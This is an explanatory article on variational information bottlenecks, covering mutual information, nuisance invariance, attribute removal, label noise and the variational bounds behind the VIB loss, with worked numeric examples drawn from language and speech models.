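# Variational information bottlenecks: separating task-relevant from nuisance information in learned representations

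## Representations, mutual information and the bottleneck idea

A variational information bottleneck is a small, noisy neural network that researchers train on the internal vectors of another network to keep the information a chosen task needs and discard as much of the rest as possible. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed compressing a signal as far as possible while preserving the information it carries about a second signal. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) turned this principle into an objective that ordinary neural network training can optimise. Researchers have since used the method to analyse language and speech models by passing a model's internal vectors through the bottleneck and examining what comes out. Information theory explains why it does not automatically follow that whatever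 survives the bottleneck is what the model encodes, or that whatever nobody can read from the compressed version is gone.

### What a word vector contains

The language model ELMo computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each word from the entire sentence, so "play" gets a different vector in every context. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compared ELMo's vectors with an older kind that is fixed for each word. The nearest neighbours of the fixed vector for "play" were a mix of verbs and nouns ("played", "playing", "game", "player"), mostly related to sport. With ELMo, "play" in a sentence about baseball was closest to its use in another sentence praising a player's excellent play, while "play" in a sentence about Broadway was closest to its use in one about actors in a successful play. ELMo's vector captures both the word's part of speech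 and its meaning, and very likely contains traces of the surrounding words too. *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck* (Li and Eisner, 2019) points out that the vector for one word may describe the next word or nearby grammatical constructions.

Suppose a linguist wants to know what this vector encodes about syntax alone. The linguist can't isolate the syntax by deleting some of the coordinates, because the different kinds of information are spread across the same ones.

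A representation, or hidden state, is the vector of numbers that a trained network computes for an input, such as a word or a slice of audio. ELMo is a pretrained model, which means its makers trained it on a broad corpus before anyone chose the task on which to examine it. It was trained to predict each word from the words before it and, in the other direction, from the words after it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT by hiding 15% of the word pieces in a text and having the network fill them in from both sides at once. BERT gives each piece a vector of 768 or 1,024 numbers, depending on the model's size.

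Speech models work in similar ways. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) started from raw audio without transcripts. Their network produces a vector about every 20 milliseconds and learns by picking out the true content of a hidden stretch from among 100 distractors. For *HuBERT* (2021), Hsu, Bolte and colleagues kept much the same architecture but trained it to predict which of several hundred automatically found clusters of sound a hidden slice belongs to. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with human transcripts. Its encoder turns sound into vectors, and its decoder turns the vectors into text; the analyses of speech in later sections use only the encoder. Different kinds of information are, if anything, more mixed in speech representations than in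 text representations. *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2024) describes representations in which pitch, loudness, syntax and meaning share the same dimensions, which makes it hard to trace whether an application built on them relies on the words or the voice.

Researchers usually start examining a representation with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the frozen representation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without changing it. When Peters and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to ELMo's vectors, it identified the part of speech correctly 97.3% of the time from the first layer and 96.8% from the second, about as well as taggers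 built for the purpose. Probes are still in everyday use. *LPASS* (2025), a work on finding software vulnerabilities with compressed language models, describes probes after each layer that predict properties as simple as the number of lines in a piece of code. Researchers disagree about what a probe's success proves, a well-known dispute that Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers* and a later section takes up. For the linguist's purpose, the more immediate limitation is that a part-of-speech probe shows that the tag can be read from the vector, but doesn't separate it from the vector's other information or measure how much other information there is.

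### Counting information in bits

Measuring "how much" requires a unit. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes anything, and for a label Y with possible values y it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

In this field, H followed by brackets, as in H(X), stands for entropy, while H alone or as one of the two variables in an expression such as I(Z;H) stands for a hidden state. If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, the entropy of its tag is 1 bit. A tag that is always "noun" has entropy 0.

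Now let someone read the tag through a faulty channel that reports the wrong tag 10% of the time. Call the report Z. After seeing the report "noun", the reader assigns probability 0.9 to noun and 0.1 to verb, and the entropy that remains is

H(Y|Z) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The reader is right nine times in ten but receives only a little over half of the tag's information, because nothing marks which reports are wrong. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the same quantity is 0.368 nats. Mutual information is symmetric, so Z carries as much information about Y as Y does about Z. It is zero only when Y and Z are independent.

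There is a second route to the same number, and the trainable form of the bottleneck relies on it. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂ (p/q).

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Before the report, the reader's probabilities were (0.5, 0.5); afterwards they are (0.9, 0.1). The divergence of the second from the first is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 bits. The report "verb" gives the same figure by symmetry, so the average over reports is also 0.531 bits. In general, mutual information is the average KL divergence of the beliefs after an observation from the beliefs before it. Unlike an everyday distance, KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in this example gives 0.737 bits.

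What happens if the report passes through a second faulty channel with the same 10% error rate? The final report is wrong whenever exactly one of the two channels errs, which is 18% of the time, and the information about the tag falls from 0.531 to 0.320 bits. No clever treatment of the first report could have raised it. This is the data processing inequality: processing cannot add information. If Z comes from X alone, with no separate access to Y, then

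I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

A pretrained model adds a hidden state H to the chain. The raw input X determines H, and the compressed code Z comes from H, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(H;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). For example, a sentence holds at least as much information about its grammar as any vector computed from it.

Linear probes often do better on deeper layers, even though those layers cannot contain more information about the label than earlier ones. Alain and Bengio show this with a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before any training, when the layers were random transformations, a linear probe's error fell from 8% to 2% through the network. The layers had not added information about the digit, but had rearranged it into a form that a linear classifier could use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a dump of the computer file that contains it. The file dump holds more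 information, but only the photograph helps a person who needs to run. Mutual information counts everything that a reader of unlimited skill could extract, and the gap between that and what an actual classifier extracts causes much of the trouble later on.

### The information bottleneck

Compression needs some standard of what may go. In the classical theory of lossy compression, the engineer supplies a distortion function, a formula for how bad it is to replace one signal with another. Tishby and colleagues objected that for speech or language hardly anyone knows the right formula, and that picking one arbitrarily amounts to picking the important features arbitrarily. Their alternative was to let a second variable define relevance. A transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, so if the words are what matters, most of the wave can go. If the speaker's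 identity is what matters, a different part has to stay. With text, part-of-speech labels would pick out one portion of the information and dictionary senses another. (Which of the discarded parts deserve the name "nuisance" is a matter of definition that the next section settles.)

Put as a constrained problem, the task is to choose a possibly random rule p(z|x) for turning inputs into codes so as to

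maximise I(Z;Y) subject to I(Z;X) ≤ C,

where C is a budget in bits. The constraint does real work. Without it, as Alemi and colleagues observe, the code Z = X would always be optimal, since by the data processing inequality nothing can beat an exact copy of the input. The standard technique for such problems moves the constraint into the objective with a weight β, which gives the loss to minimise:

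L = −I(Z;Y) + β I(Z;X).

The objective adds 1 for every bit that the code keeps about the label and subtracts the compression weight β for every bit it keeps about the input, so a larger β means more compression. Tishby and colleagues put their β on the label term, so in their paper a larger value means less compression. Their β is the reciprocal of the β used here.

To illustrate the loss, suppose each input consists of a tag (noun or verb) and a theme (sport or theatre), chosen independently, with both options equally likely in each case. If the tag is the label, the input contains 2 bits of information, 1 of which is relevant.

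| What the code keeps | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y) | Loss at β = 0 | Loss at β = 0.5 | Loss at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and theme | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Tag only | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Theme only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Tag with 10% errors | 0.531 | 0.531 | −0.531 | −0.266 | 0.531 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty on information, a code that keeps the theme ties with one that drops it, so training has no reason to drop it. At β = 0.5, the code with only the tag is the single best. At β = 2, keeping a bit about the tag adds more to the penalty than it gains in prediction, so the best code is empty. The procedure needs no definition of a theme and no instruction to remove it. It drops the theme because keeping it adds to the penalty without improving prediction. To apply the same idea to a pretrained model, one replaces the raw input X in the second term with the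 hidden state H, as Mohebbi and colleagues do, and the penalty then applies to each bit the code keeps about H.

Tishby and colleagues also derived the form that the best code must take. In the notation used here,

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)] / β), with the KL divergence in nats.

An input x should usually receive the code z when the two give nearly the same predictions about the label. Inputs that predict the same label distribution therefore share codes, even if they differ in every other way. The distortion measure, which the classical theory assumes, is derived here as a KL divergence.

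The formula is circular, because both p(z) and p(y|z) depend on the rule it defines. Tishby and colleagues therefore solved it by iteration. They started with a guessed rule, computed how often each code occurs and which labels go with it, updated the rule, and repeated. They proved that the procedure converges, though not that it always reaches the same solution. But it needs a table with an entry for every pair of input and code. They assumed finite sets and advised cutting a continuous space into cells first. This works for grouping a vocabulary of words, but not for an ELMo vector of 1,024 numbers, where even cutting each coordinate in half produces 2¹⁰²⁴ cells, or about 10³⁰⁸. Without a table, the sums become integrals over unknown distributions.

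Alemi and colleagues name one other case in which the exact calculation was feasible, when all the variables are jointly Gaussian. Mutual information then depends only on variances and correlations, and the best code is a linear projection with added noise. But a part-of-speech tag is a category, so it cannot be jointly Gaussian with anything, and a linear rule misses whatever the vector encodes nonlinearly. For about fifteen years, the principle therefore could not be applied to the kind of data that deep networks produce. Alemi and colleagues solved this by replacing both mutual information terms with bounds that a network can compute. The derivation of these bounds comes after the discussion of nuisances.

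### Why fewer dimensions are not enough

The number of dimensions in a representation does not limit how much information it can hold, which weakens a simpler and common remedy: passing the vector through a narrower layer, say from 1,024 numbers down to 10, and training that layer on the task. For example, one could scale each of the 1,024 coordinates to lie between 0 and 1, keep four decimal digits of each, and write all the digits in order after a single decimal point. The result is one real number with 4,096 digits, from which anyone can recover all 1,024 rounded coordinates. Li and Eisner state the general rule that a deterministic map loses information only where it sends different inputs to the same output. A trained network is unlikely to learn such an encoding, so narrow layers do lose information in practice, but we can't determine how much from the layer's width. Principal component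 analysis, the standard way to reduce dimensions, also ignores the task. It keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, whether or not those directions encode syntax.

Noise does set a limit. If a number has a Gaussian distribution with variance S, and Gaussian noise with variance N blurs it, the blurred version carries

½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

about the original. With a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, that is 3.33 bits. With equal strengths it is half a bit, and as the noise shrinks to nothing the figure grows without bound, which is the digit trick again. Width matters much less. A code of 256 independent coordinates, each with noise 100 times as strong as the signal, carries about 1.8 bits in total, less than the single clean coordinate does.

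A noisy code can have many dimensions and still hold little information. Li and Eisner see an advantage in the extra dimensions, because the amount of information kept can then vary from word to word. For an adjective, a parser may need only the part of speech. For a verb, it also needs the number and whether the verb takes an object, and for a preposition it may need the identity of the word itself. A fixed cut to ten dimensions gives all three the same space, whereas a penalty on average information lets the code keep more bits where the parse depends on them. When Li and Eisner compared codes that kept equal amounts of information about the input, those with 5 dimensions supported parsing about as well as those with 256, which were noisier in each dimension.

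## What counts as task-relevant and what counts as nuisance

In the earlier example of a tag and a theme, the compression penalty removed the theme without anyone naming it, because the theme was independent of the tag. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a nuisance by the same kind of independence and proves a limit on how much of any nuisance a compressed code can retain.

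A code Z of the input X is sufficient for the label Y if it keeps all the information X has about Y, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). A sufficient code is minimal if no other sufficient code keeps less information about the input, I(Z;X). A nuisance N is a variable that affects the input but is independent of the label, so that I(N;Y) = 0. A code is invariant to N if it carries no information about N, so that I(Z;N) = 0. A copy of the input is always sufficient but rarely minimal. A constant code is invariant to every nuisance, but it is useless because it also carries no information about the label.

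With a discrete label, Achille and Soatto show that one can always write the input as

x = f(y, n), with n independent of y.

We can construct n by lining up all the inputs that share a label in some fixed order, giving each a stretch of the line proportional to its probability. We then draw n at random between 0 and 1 and pick the input at that fraction of the way along. If y is the part of speech, y determines whether the input is a noun or a verb, and n determines which word it is and in which sentence. This n contains everything about the input beyond the label, but it need not correspond to a recognizable property such as topic or pitch. For example, an n of 0.3 could pick out a noun from a sports report when y is "noun" and a verb from a theatre review when y is "verb".

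### Why removing the surplus removes every nuisance

The central result takes four steps to derive and uses the conditional mutual information I(Z;Y|N), which is the information the code Z provides about the label Y when N is already known.

1. The label and the nuisance can influence the code only through the input. By the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X).
2. Information about a pair of variables splits into two parts: I(Z;Y,N) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N).
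3. Since Y and N are independent, knowing N leaves the uncertainty about Y at H(Y), and so I(Z;Y|N) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,N). Extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average, so H(Y|Z,N) is at most H(Y|Z). Therefore I(Z;Y|N) ≥ I(Z;Y).
4. Together these give I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y). If the code is sufficient, I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y), and

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the surplus, the information the code keeps about the input beyond what is needed to predict the label. Because N does not appear in it, the bound holds for every nuisance, including unidentified ones, and training needs no nuisance annotations. For a bottleneck on a pretrained model, the same derivation holds with the hidden state H in place of X.

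Suppose the input consists of one fair label bit and three other fair bits, B₁, B₂ and B₃, all independent.

| What the code keeps | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y) | Limit on leakage | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four bits | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 bits about the three nuisances together |
| Label and B₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit about B₁ |
| Label and whether B₁ equals B₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | Nothing about B₁ or B₂ alone, 1 bit about the pair |
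| Label only | 1 | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| B₁ only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit about B₁ |

In the third row, testing for B₁ and B₂ separately would find nothing, although the code contains one bit about their combination. The last row shows why subtracting I(X;Y) requires a sufficient code. The code there holds 0 bits about the label, so subtracting I(X;Y) = 1 instead of I(Z;Y) = 0 would wrongly suggest that nothing leaks. Trained codes are seldom exactly sufficient, so subtracting I(Z;Y) is safer.

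How much of the surplus is really about nuisances depends on how far the input determines the label. For the complete nuisance n from the decomposition, step 1 becomes an equality, and

I(Z;n) = I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) − ε.

The residual ε equals I(Z;Y|n) − I(X;Y) and lies between 0 and H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. When the input determines the label, ε is zero and every surplus bit is about n. In that case, a sufficient code is invariant exactly when it is minimal. Achille and Soatto add that minimising the bottleneck loss yields such a code in the limit as β approaches zero.

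To illustrate the effect, they trained a classifier on 40 attributes of photographed faces, then trained a second network to draw a face from the classifier's code. As they strengthened the compression, the drawn faces kept the original's hair colour, sex and expression, but the background and hairstyle changed. The experiment penalised information in the network's weights, which they connect to the code through a separate bound, so it illustrates the inequality without testing it directly.

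Researchers still rely on the result. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) cites it to explain why compression removes nuisances. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses it only as motivation, because a code with surplus information is not guaranteed to be free of nuisances. The later section on testing for leakage considers how large the surplus is in trained bottlenecks.

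### When the input does not determine the label

Achille and Soatto ignore the residual, arguing that H(Y|X) is usually zero, or at least far smaller than the information in the code. This is less safe for a code of only a few bits. For example, if the input is one fair bit and the label copies it with 10% random errors, I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits. A sufficient code must keep the whole input bit, which leaves a surplus of 0.469 bits. The complete nuisance here is whether an error occurred. The code reveals nothing about this because errors occur independently of the input, so the residual accounts for the entire surplus, and the limit is loose but harmless.

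An example in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) is more troublesome. The input is a random digit from 0 to 7 plus 16 irrelevant bits, 19 bits in all. The correct label is 1 if the digit is 4 or more, but the recorded label is wrong 20% of the time for even digits and 10% of the time for odd ones. Nikolaou proves that the minimal sufficient code is the vector of class probabilities. That vector takes four equally likely values here, so the code needs 2 bits, one for whether the digit is 4 or more and one for whether it is odd or even.

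Oddness is independent of the label, because half the labels are 1 among even digits and half among odd ones. By definition, then, it is a nuisance, and yet every sufficient code must retain it in full, since it determines how confident the prediction should be. Real features can behave in the same way. A noisy recording may be no likelier to contain one word than another, but the noise level still helps a speech recogniser judge how sure to be. A minimal code is therefore as insensitive to nuisances as a sufficient code can be, which is not always the same as invariant. (If the task is only to name the likelier class, and not to give its probability, 1 bit is enough in Nikolaou's example and the conflict disappears.)

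### Attributes that go with the label

A more common difficulty is that the attribute someone wants to remove also helps predict the label. Let A be a binary attribute that agrees with a fair binary label Y 90% of the time. A shares 0.531 bits with Y, the same amount as in the faulty channel example, so it is not a nuisance under the definition and the limit above doesn't apply. The smallest possible sufficient code, Z = Y, still contains those 0.531 bits about A, so anyone who reads the code can guess A correctly 90% of the time. Further compression can remove this information about A only by also removing information about the label.

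In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) studied which combinations of I(Z;Y) and I(Z;A) a code can reach when the input determines both the label Y and the attribute A. They point out that if Y and A are dependent, there may be no code that keeps everything about Y and nothing about A. We can calculate the best compromise for the attribute that matches the label 90% of the time. A code that is independent of A must have the same distribution of values in both groups. Only 10% of the labels in the A = 1 group are 0, so the code can signal "certainly 0" for at most 10% of that group, and hence for at most 10% of the other. The same limit applies to "certainly 1". In the remaining 80% of cases, the best such code gives no information about the label. It therefore keeps 0.2 of the label's 1 bit, and a decoder that uses it is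 right 60% of the time instead of always.

Compression alone will not give up predictive information to remove an unwanted attribute A, because A does not appear in the objective. Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019) note in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* that without annotations of the unwanted attribute, no method can tell a biased predictive factor from a legitimate one.

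### Penalising a named attribute

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, added the attribute to the bottleneck loss as a third term:

L = −I(Z;Y) + β I(Z;X) + λ I(Z;A).

The result is now called the conditional VIB. The new term is hard to compute directly, but since the code depends on A only through the input, it equals I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|A). The first part is the ordinary compression term, so its weight rises from β to β + λ. For the second part, Moyer and colleagues train an extra decoder to rebuild the input from the code and the true value of A. Because this decoder already receives A, storing A in the code uses bits without improving reconstruction. The method needs annotations of A only during training.

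They tested it on US census data, where the label is which side of a $50,000 threshold a person falls on and the attribute is gender. A classifier using the code predicted the label with 84.2% accuracy, and a separate classifier predicted gender from it with 77.6% accuracy. Always guessing the more common gender gives 67.5%, so the code still contained information about gender, though less than the codes from two earlier methods, which allowed 88.2% and 88.8%. *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting* (Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) reports very different figures for the conditional VIB on the same dataset. Gender could be predicted with only 68% accuracy, barely better than guessing, but accuracy on the label was 69%, worse than the 75.2% that Moyer and colleagues give for always guessing the more common label.

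Adversarial forgetting, the method that Jaiswal and colleagues propose in its place, first trains an encoder to keep everything about the input. A second network produces a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies the encoding by it, coordinate by coordinate. A classifier then predicts the label from the masked code while an adversary tries to predict the attribute, and the adversary's errors train only the mask. On the census data, the label was predicted with 85% accuracy and the attribute with 67%, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. This is weaker evidence of removal than it seems, because the code could still inform an observer about the attribute without changing the observer's guess, for example by moving the estimate for one person from 67% to 55%.

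Removing an attribute that is independent of the label can leave task accuracy unchanged. In a set of synthetic images of simple shapes, Jaiswal and colleagues predicted shape while removing position, and predicted scale while removing orientation. Accuracy was 99% on both tasks with and without the removal. The accuracy of predicting the removed attribute from the representation fell to chance in both cases, from 94% to 50% for position and from 40% to 25% for orientation.

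In *Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) combine an adversary with a VIB to detect synthetic speech. They found that the genuine and faked recordings in ASVspoof 5, a large dataset, contain different sentences. When they grouped the training recordings into 32 clusters by linguistic content, most clusters contained only fakes. A detector can therefore score well by learning which sentences appear in the fakes, but that is useless on other recordings.

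To suppress the words, Dao and colleagues gave the detector a second branch that tries to reproduce the linguistic features found by a separate model. A gradient reversal layer sits between this branch and the shared speech encoder. It leaves the signal unchanged on the forward pass but flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass, so the encoder learns to make the words harder for the branch to recover. The encoder may also discard useful acoustic clues that happen to go with the words. To protect them, the VIB in the linguistic branch limits what the branch can pick up, which is meant to confine the reversal to the dominant linguistic content.

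The measure was the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. Pooled over nine other datasets, it fell from 13.67% for the baseline to 9.56% with gradient reversal and 8.72% with the VIB added. On ASVspoof 5's own evaluation set, the full system's rate was 5.26%, compared with 3.30% to 4.33% for four leading entries in the associated challenge. Discarding information about the words presumably explains some of that gap, but those entries are different systems, so the gap doesn't measure that effect alone.

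### Errors in the labels

The bottleneck loss uses the labels as recorded, including any mistakes. If an annotator marks a cat as a dog, the loss is lower when the code predicts "dog". Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* that this makes the method inherently vulnerable to label noise. They trained a VIB on small photographs in ten categories, using several sets of labels from human annotators. Accuracy was 86.1% with 9% of the labels wrong, about 83.7% with 17% to 18% wrong, and 73.8% with 40% wrong.

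Bad labels hurt any classifier, so comparing the VIB with an ordinary network is more informative, but the evidence is inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report 73.8% accuracy for the VIB and 77.8% for the same kind of image network without a bottleneck, under what they describe as artificial errors that turn each class into a similar one. However, 73.8% is also their result for the worst human labels, and their full results give the VIB 79.3% under the artificial errors, which would put it ahead. In a second comparison, with labels replaced at random at a rate of 50%, the ordinary network reached 79.4%, while the VIB with β at 0.01 fell to 10%, which is chance. In the full results, a VIB reaches 72.6% under the same noise, so a fall to chance is not inevitable, though that is still lower than the ordinary network's score.

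Whether label errors count as relevant information depends on how they arise. If the chance of an error depends only on the true class, nothing else in the input predicts which items are mislabelled, so with unlimited data a code could gain nothing by trying to predict the errors. With a finite training set, a network can still memorise the wrong labels one by one. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured how much information predictions carried about the noisy labels beyond the true class, using 89 training runs of simple networks without a bottleneck on handwritten digits. This information rose on the training set as the networks memorised the errors, but stayed near zero on new digits with freshly drawn noisy labels.

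Human labeling errors, by contrast, depend on the input. If annotators tend to mistake a certain kind of cat for a dog, the features of those cats predict the recorded label on new photographs as well as on the training photographs. A sufficient code has to keep those features, and compression will not remove them at any sample size.

Huang and colleagues' remedy uses two encoders, one for features that predict correct labels and one for features that predict the errors. It trains the first on examples that look clean and the second on examples that look corrupted, and penalises information that the two share. With the worst human labels, it raised accuracy from 73.8% to 88.0%. Correcting the labels first with an existing method called ProMix and then training an ordinary VIB reached 91.2%, although the paper includes a theorem that such two-stage schemes lose information. Both methods improve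 accuracy by changing what the code has to predict, since no choice of β can distinguish a wrong label from a right one.

### Relevant to which task, and in which data

Whether a feature is signal or nuisance depends as much on the data as on the task. In the experiment with synthetic shapes, scale was the label of one task and irrelevant to the other. Similarly, a speaker's identity is the signal for voice recognition but usually a nuisance for transcription. The data can also make an otherwise irrelevant feature predictive. The sentence a person speaks has no bearing on whether the voice is real, but within ASVspoof 5 it predicts whether the voice is real, so the training objective favors keeping it. The same could happen with the tag and the theme. In a corpus where 90% of the words about sport were nouns and 90% of those about theatre were verbs, the theme would share 0.531 bits with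 the tag, so a code that kept the tag would also contain information about the theme.

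## The noisy encoder and the variational bound

The bottleneck loss −I(Z;Y) + β I(Z;X) defines which features are worth keeping, but nobody can compute either term for a vector of 1,024 numbers. Alemi and colleagues replaced both terms with bounds that a network can compute. Apart from a constant, their loss is never lower than the true one, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the true loss.

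They start with a stochastic encoder p(z|x), a network that maps each input to a probability distribution and then draws the code from it at random. Together with the data, the encoder determines how often each code occurs overall and which labels go with it:

p(z) = ∫ p(x) p(z|x) dx,

p(y|z) = ∫ p(x) p(y|x) p(z|x) dx / p(z).

Both integrals run over all possible inputs. For parsing, Li and Eisner explain that computing the probability of a parse given a sequence of codes would require finding the sentences most likely to have produced those codes, and those sentences might not appear in any corpus. The variational method avoids this search by replacing p(y|z) with a second network, the decoder q(y|z), and p(z) with a simple reference distribution r(z).

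### A lower bound from the decoder

Write E for the average over inputs, labels and codes. Since H(Y|Z) = −E[ln p(y|z)],

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[ln p(y|z)].

Multiplying and dividing by q(y|z) inside the logarithm changes nothing and splits the last term in two:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[ln q(y|z)] + E[ln (p(y|z) / q(y|z))].

For any one code, the final term is the KL divergence of the true label probabilities from the decoder's prediction. It cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound:

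I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[ln q(y|z)].

The quantity −E[ln q(y|z)] is the cross-entropy, the loss that ordinary classifiers minimise. H(Y) depends only on the labels, and training can ignore it.

The first section's faulty channel, which has a 10% error rate and carries 0.531 bits about the tag, illustrates the gap. A decoder that assigns probability 0.9 to the reported tag has a cross-entropy of 0.469 bits, and the bound is exactly 0.531. An underconfident decoder that assigns 0.8 gets a bound of 0.478, and an overconfident one that assigns 0.99 gets 0.323. The shortfalls, 0.053 and 0.208 bits, are the KL divergences of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.8, 0.2) and from (0.99, 0.01). All three decoders are right 90% of the time, so accuracy would not distinguish them.

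### An upper bound from the reference distribution

The same manoeuvre works for the compression term, with r(z) in place of p(z):

I(Z;X) = E[ln (p(z|x) / p(z))] = E[ln (p(z|x) / r(z))] − KL(p(z)‖r(z)).

This time the KL divergence enters with a minus sign, and leaving it out gives an upper bound:

I(Z;X) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))].

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) traces both bounds to Barber and Agakov (2003). The right-hand side is called the rate. Suppose the input to the faulty channel is just the tag, so that the code keeps 0.531 bits about it. The two reports are equally common, so a reference distribution of (0.5, 0.5) matches their frequencies and gives a rate equal to the 0.531 bits kept. A poor choice such as (0.7, 0.3) gives a rate of 0.657 bits, and the excess of 0.126 bits is the KL divergence of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.7, 0.3).

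Putting the two bounds together gives the VIB loss:

L = E[−ln q(y|z)] + β E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))].

Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, prove in two lines what separates it from the exact objective. In the notation used here,

L = H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X) + E[KL(p(y|z)‖q(y|z))] + β KL(p(z)‖r(z)).

The decoder and the reference distribution affect only the last two terms, so improving them only tightens the bounds. For this reason, Li and Eisner alternate their training, updating the encoder in one pass through the data and q and r in the next. The encoder affects all four terms, so of two equally informative codes, training will favor the one that the decoder can decode more accurately and whose overall distribution is closer to r.

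Both errors are on the safe side for anyone worried about nuisances. The limit from the previous section, I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y), becomes

I(Z;N) ≤ rate + cross-entropy − H(Y),

and every term on the right can be estimated. With a fair binary label, a rate of 3 bits and a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits, the code holds at most 2.2 bits about any nuisance. A bad decoder or a badly chosen r makes this ceiling higher than necessary, never too low. The cross-entropy has to come from data that the decoder was not trained on, because a decoder that has memorised its training labels looks better than it is.

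### The Gaussian encoder

In the usual form, the encoder outputs two numbers for each dimension of the code, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the code is a draw from the Gaussian they describe. The reference r is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in every dimension. The KL divergence then has an exact formula. For one dimension, the two log densities differ by

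ln p(z|x) − ln r(z) = −½ ln σ² − (z − μ)²/(2σ²) + z²/2.

Averaged over draws of z, (z − μ)² equals σ² and z² equals μ² + σ². Substituting these and adding up the dimensions gives

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1), in nats.

| μ | σ | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.44 | 2.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 3.62 | 5.23 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.81 | 1.16 |

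A dimension has zero penalty only if it produces standard normal noise for every input. Moving the mean away from zero or reducing the noise adds a penalty. The dimension in the last row, with mean 0 and extra noise, carries no information about the input, so its penalty comes only from the mismatch with r.

For a code of two dimensions, the KL divergences add. If an input gets μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.5 in the first dimension and μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.98 in the second, the total is 1.443 + 0.005 = 1.449 nats, or 2.09 bits. The second dimension is almost unused for this input. Other inputs may use both, so the number of useful dimensions can vary from word to word. The rate is the average of this total over all inputs.

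The bound can be loose when r is a standard normal. Suppose the input is a tag that is equally likely to be noun or verb, and the encoder gives nouns a mean of 0.9, verbs a mean of −0.9, and both a variance of 0.19. The codes then have mean 0 and variance 1 overall, like the reference. But their distribution has two humps and the reference has one, so the rate is 1.20 bits, even though the true information is about 0.92 bits and the input contains only 1 bit.

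A more flexible reference reduces the excess. Li and Eisner learn the means and variances of r along with the rest of the model. *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the data, which gave better accuracy than the plain VIB in its experiments. Poole and colleagues avoid learning r by setting it, for each input in a batch, to the average of the encoder's distributions for all the other inputs. Including the input itself in that average turns the upper bound into a lower one, so the two bracket the true value. However, the lower bound can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size.

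### Sampling without blocking the gradient

Training needs the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The random draw gets in the way, because the parameters of the encoder influence the code only by altering the odds of each value. One can estimate the gradient from the odds alone, but Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, rejected that estimator as far too variable to be practical. Their alternative, the reparameterisation trick, moves the randomness outside the network. Draw ε from a standard normal distribution and compute

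z = μ + σε.

This z has the same distribution as before, but for a given ε it is an ordinary function of μ and σ. Raising μ by some amount raises z by the same amount, and raising σ by some amount changes z by ε times that amount.

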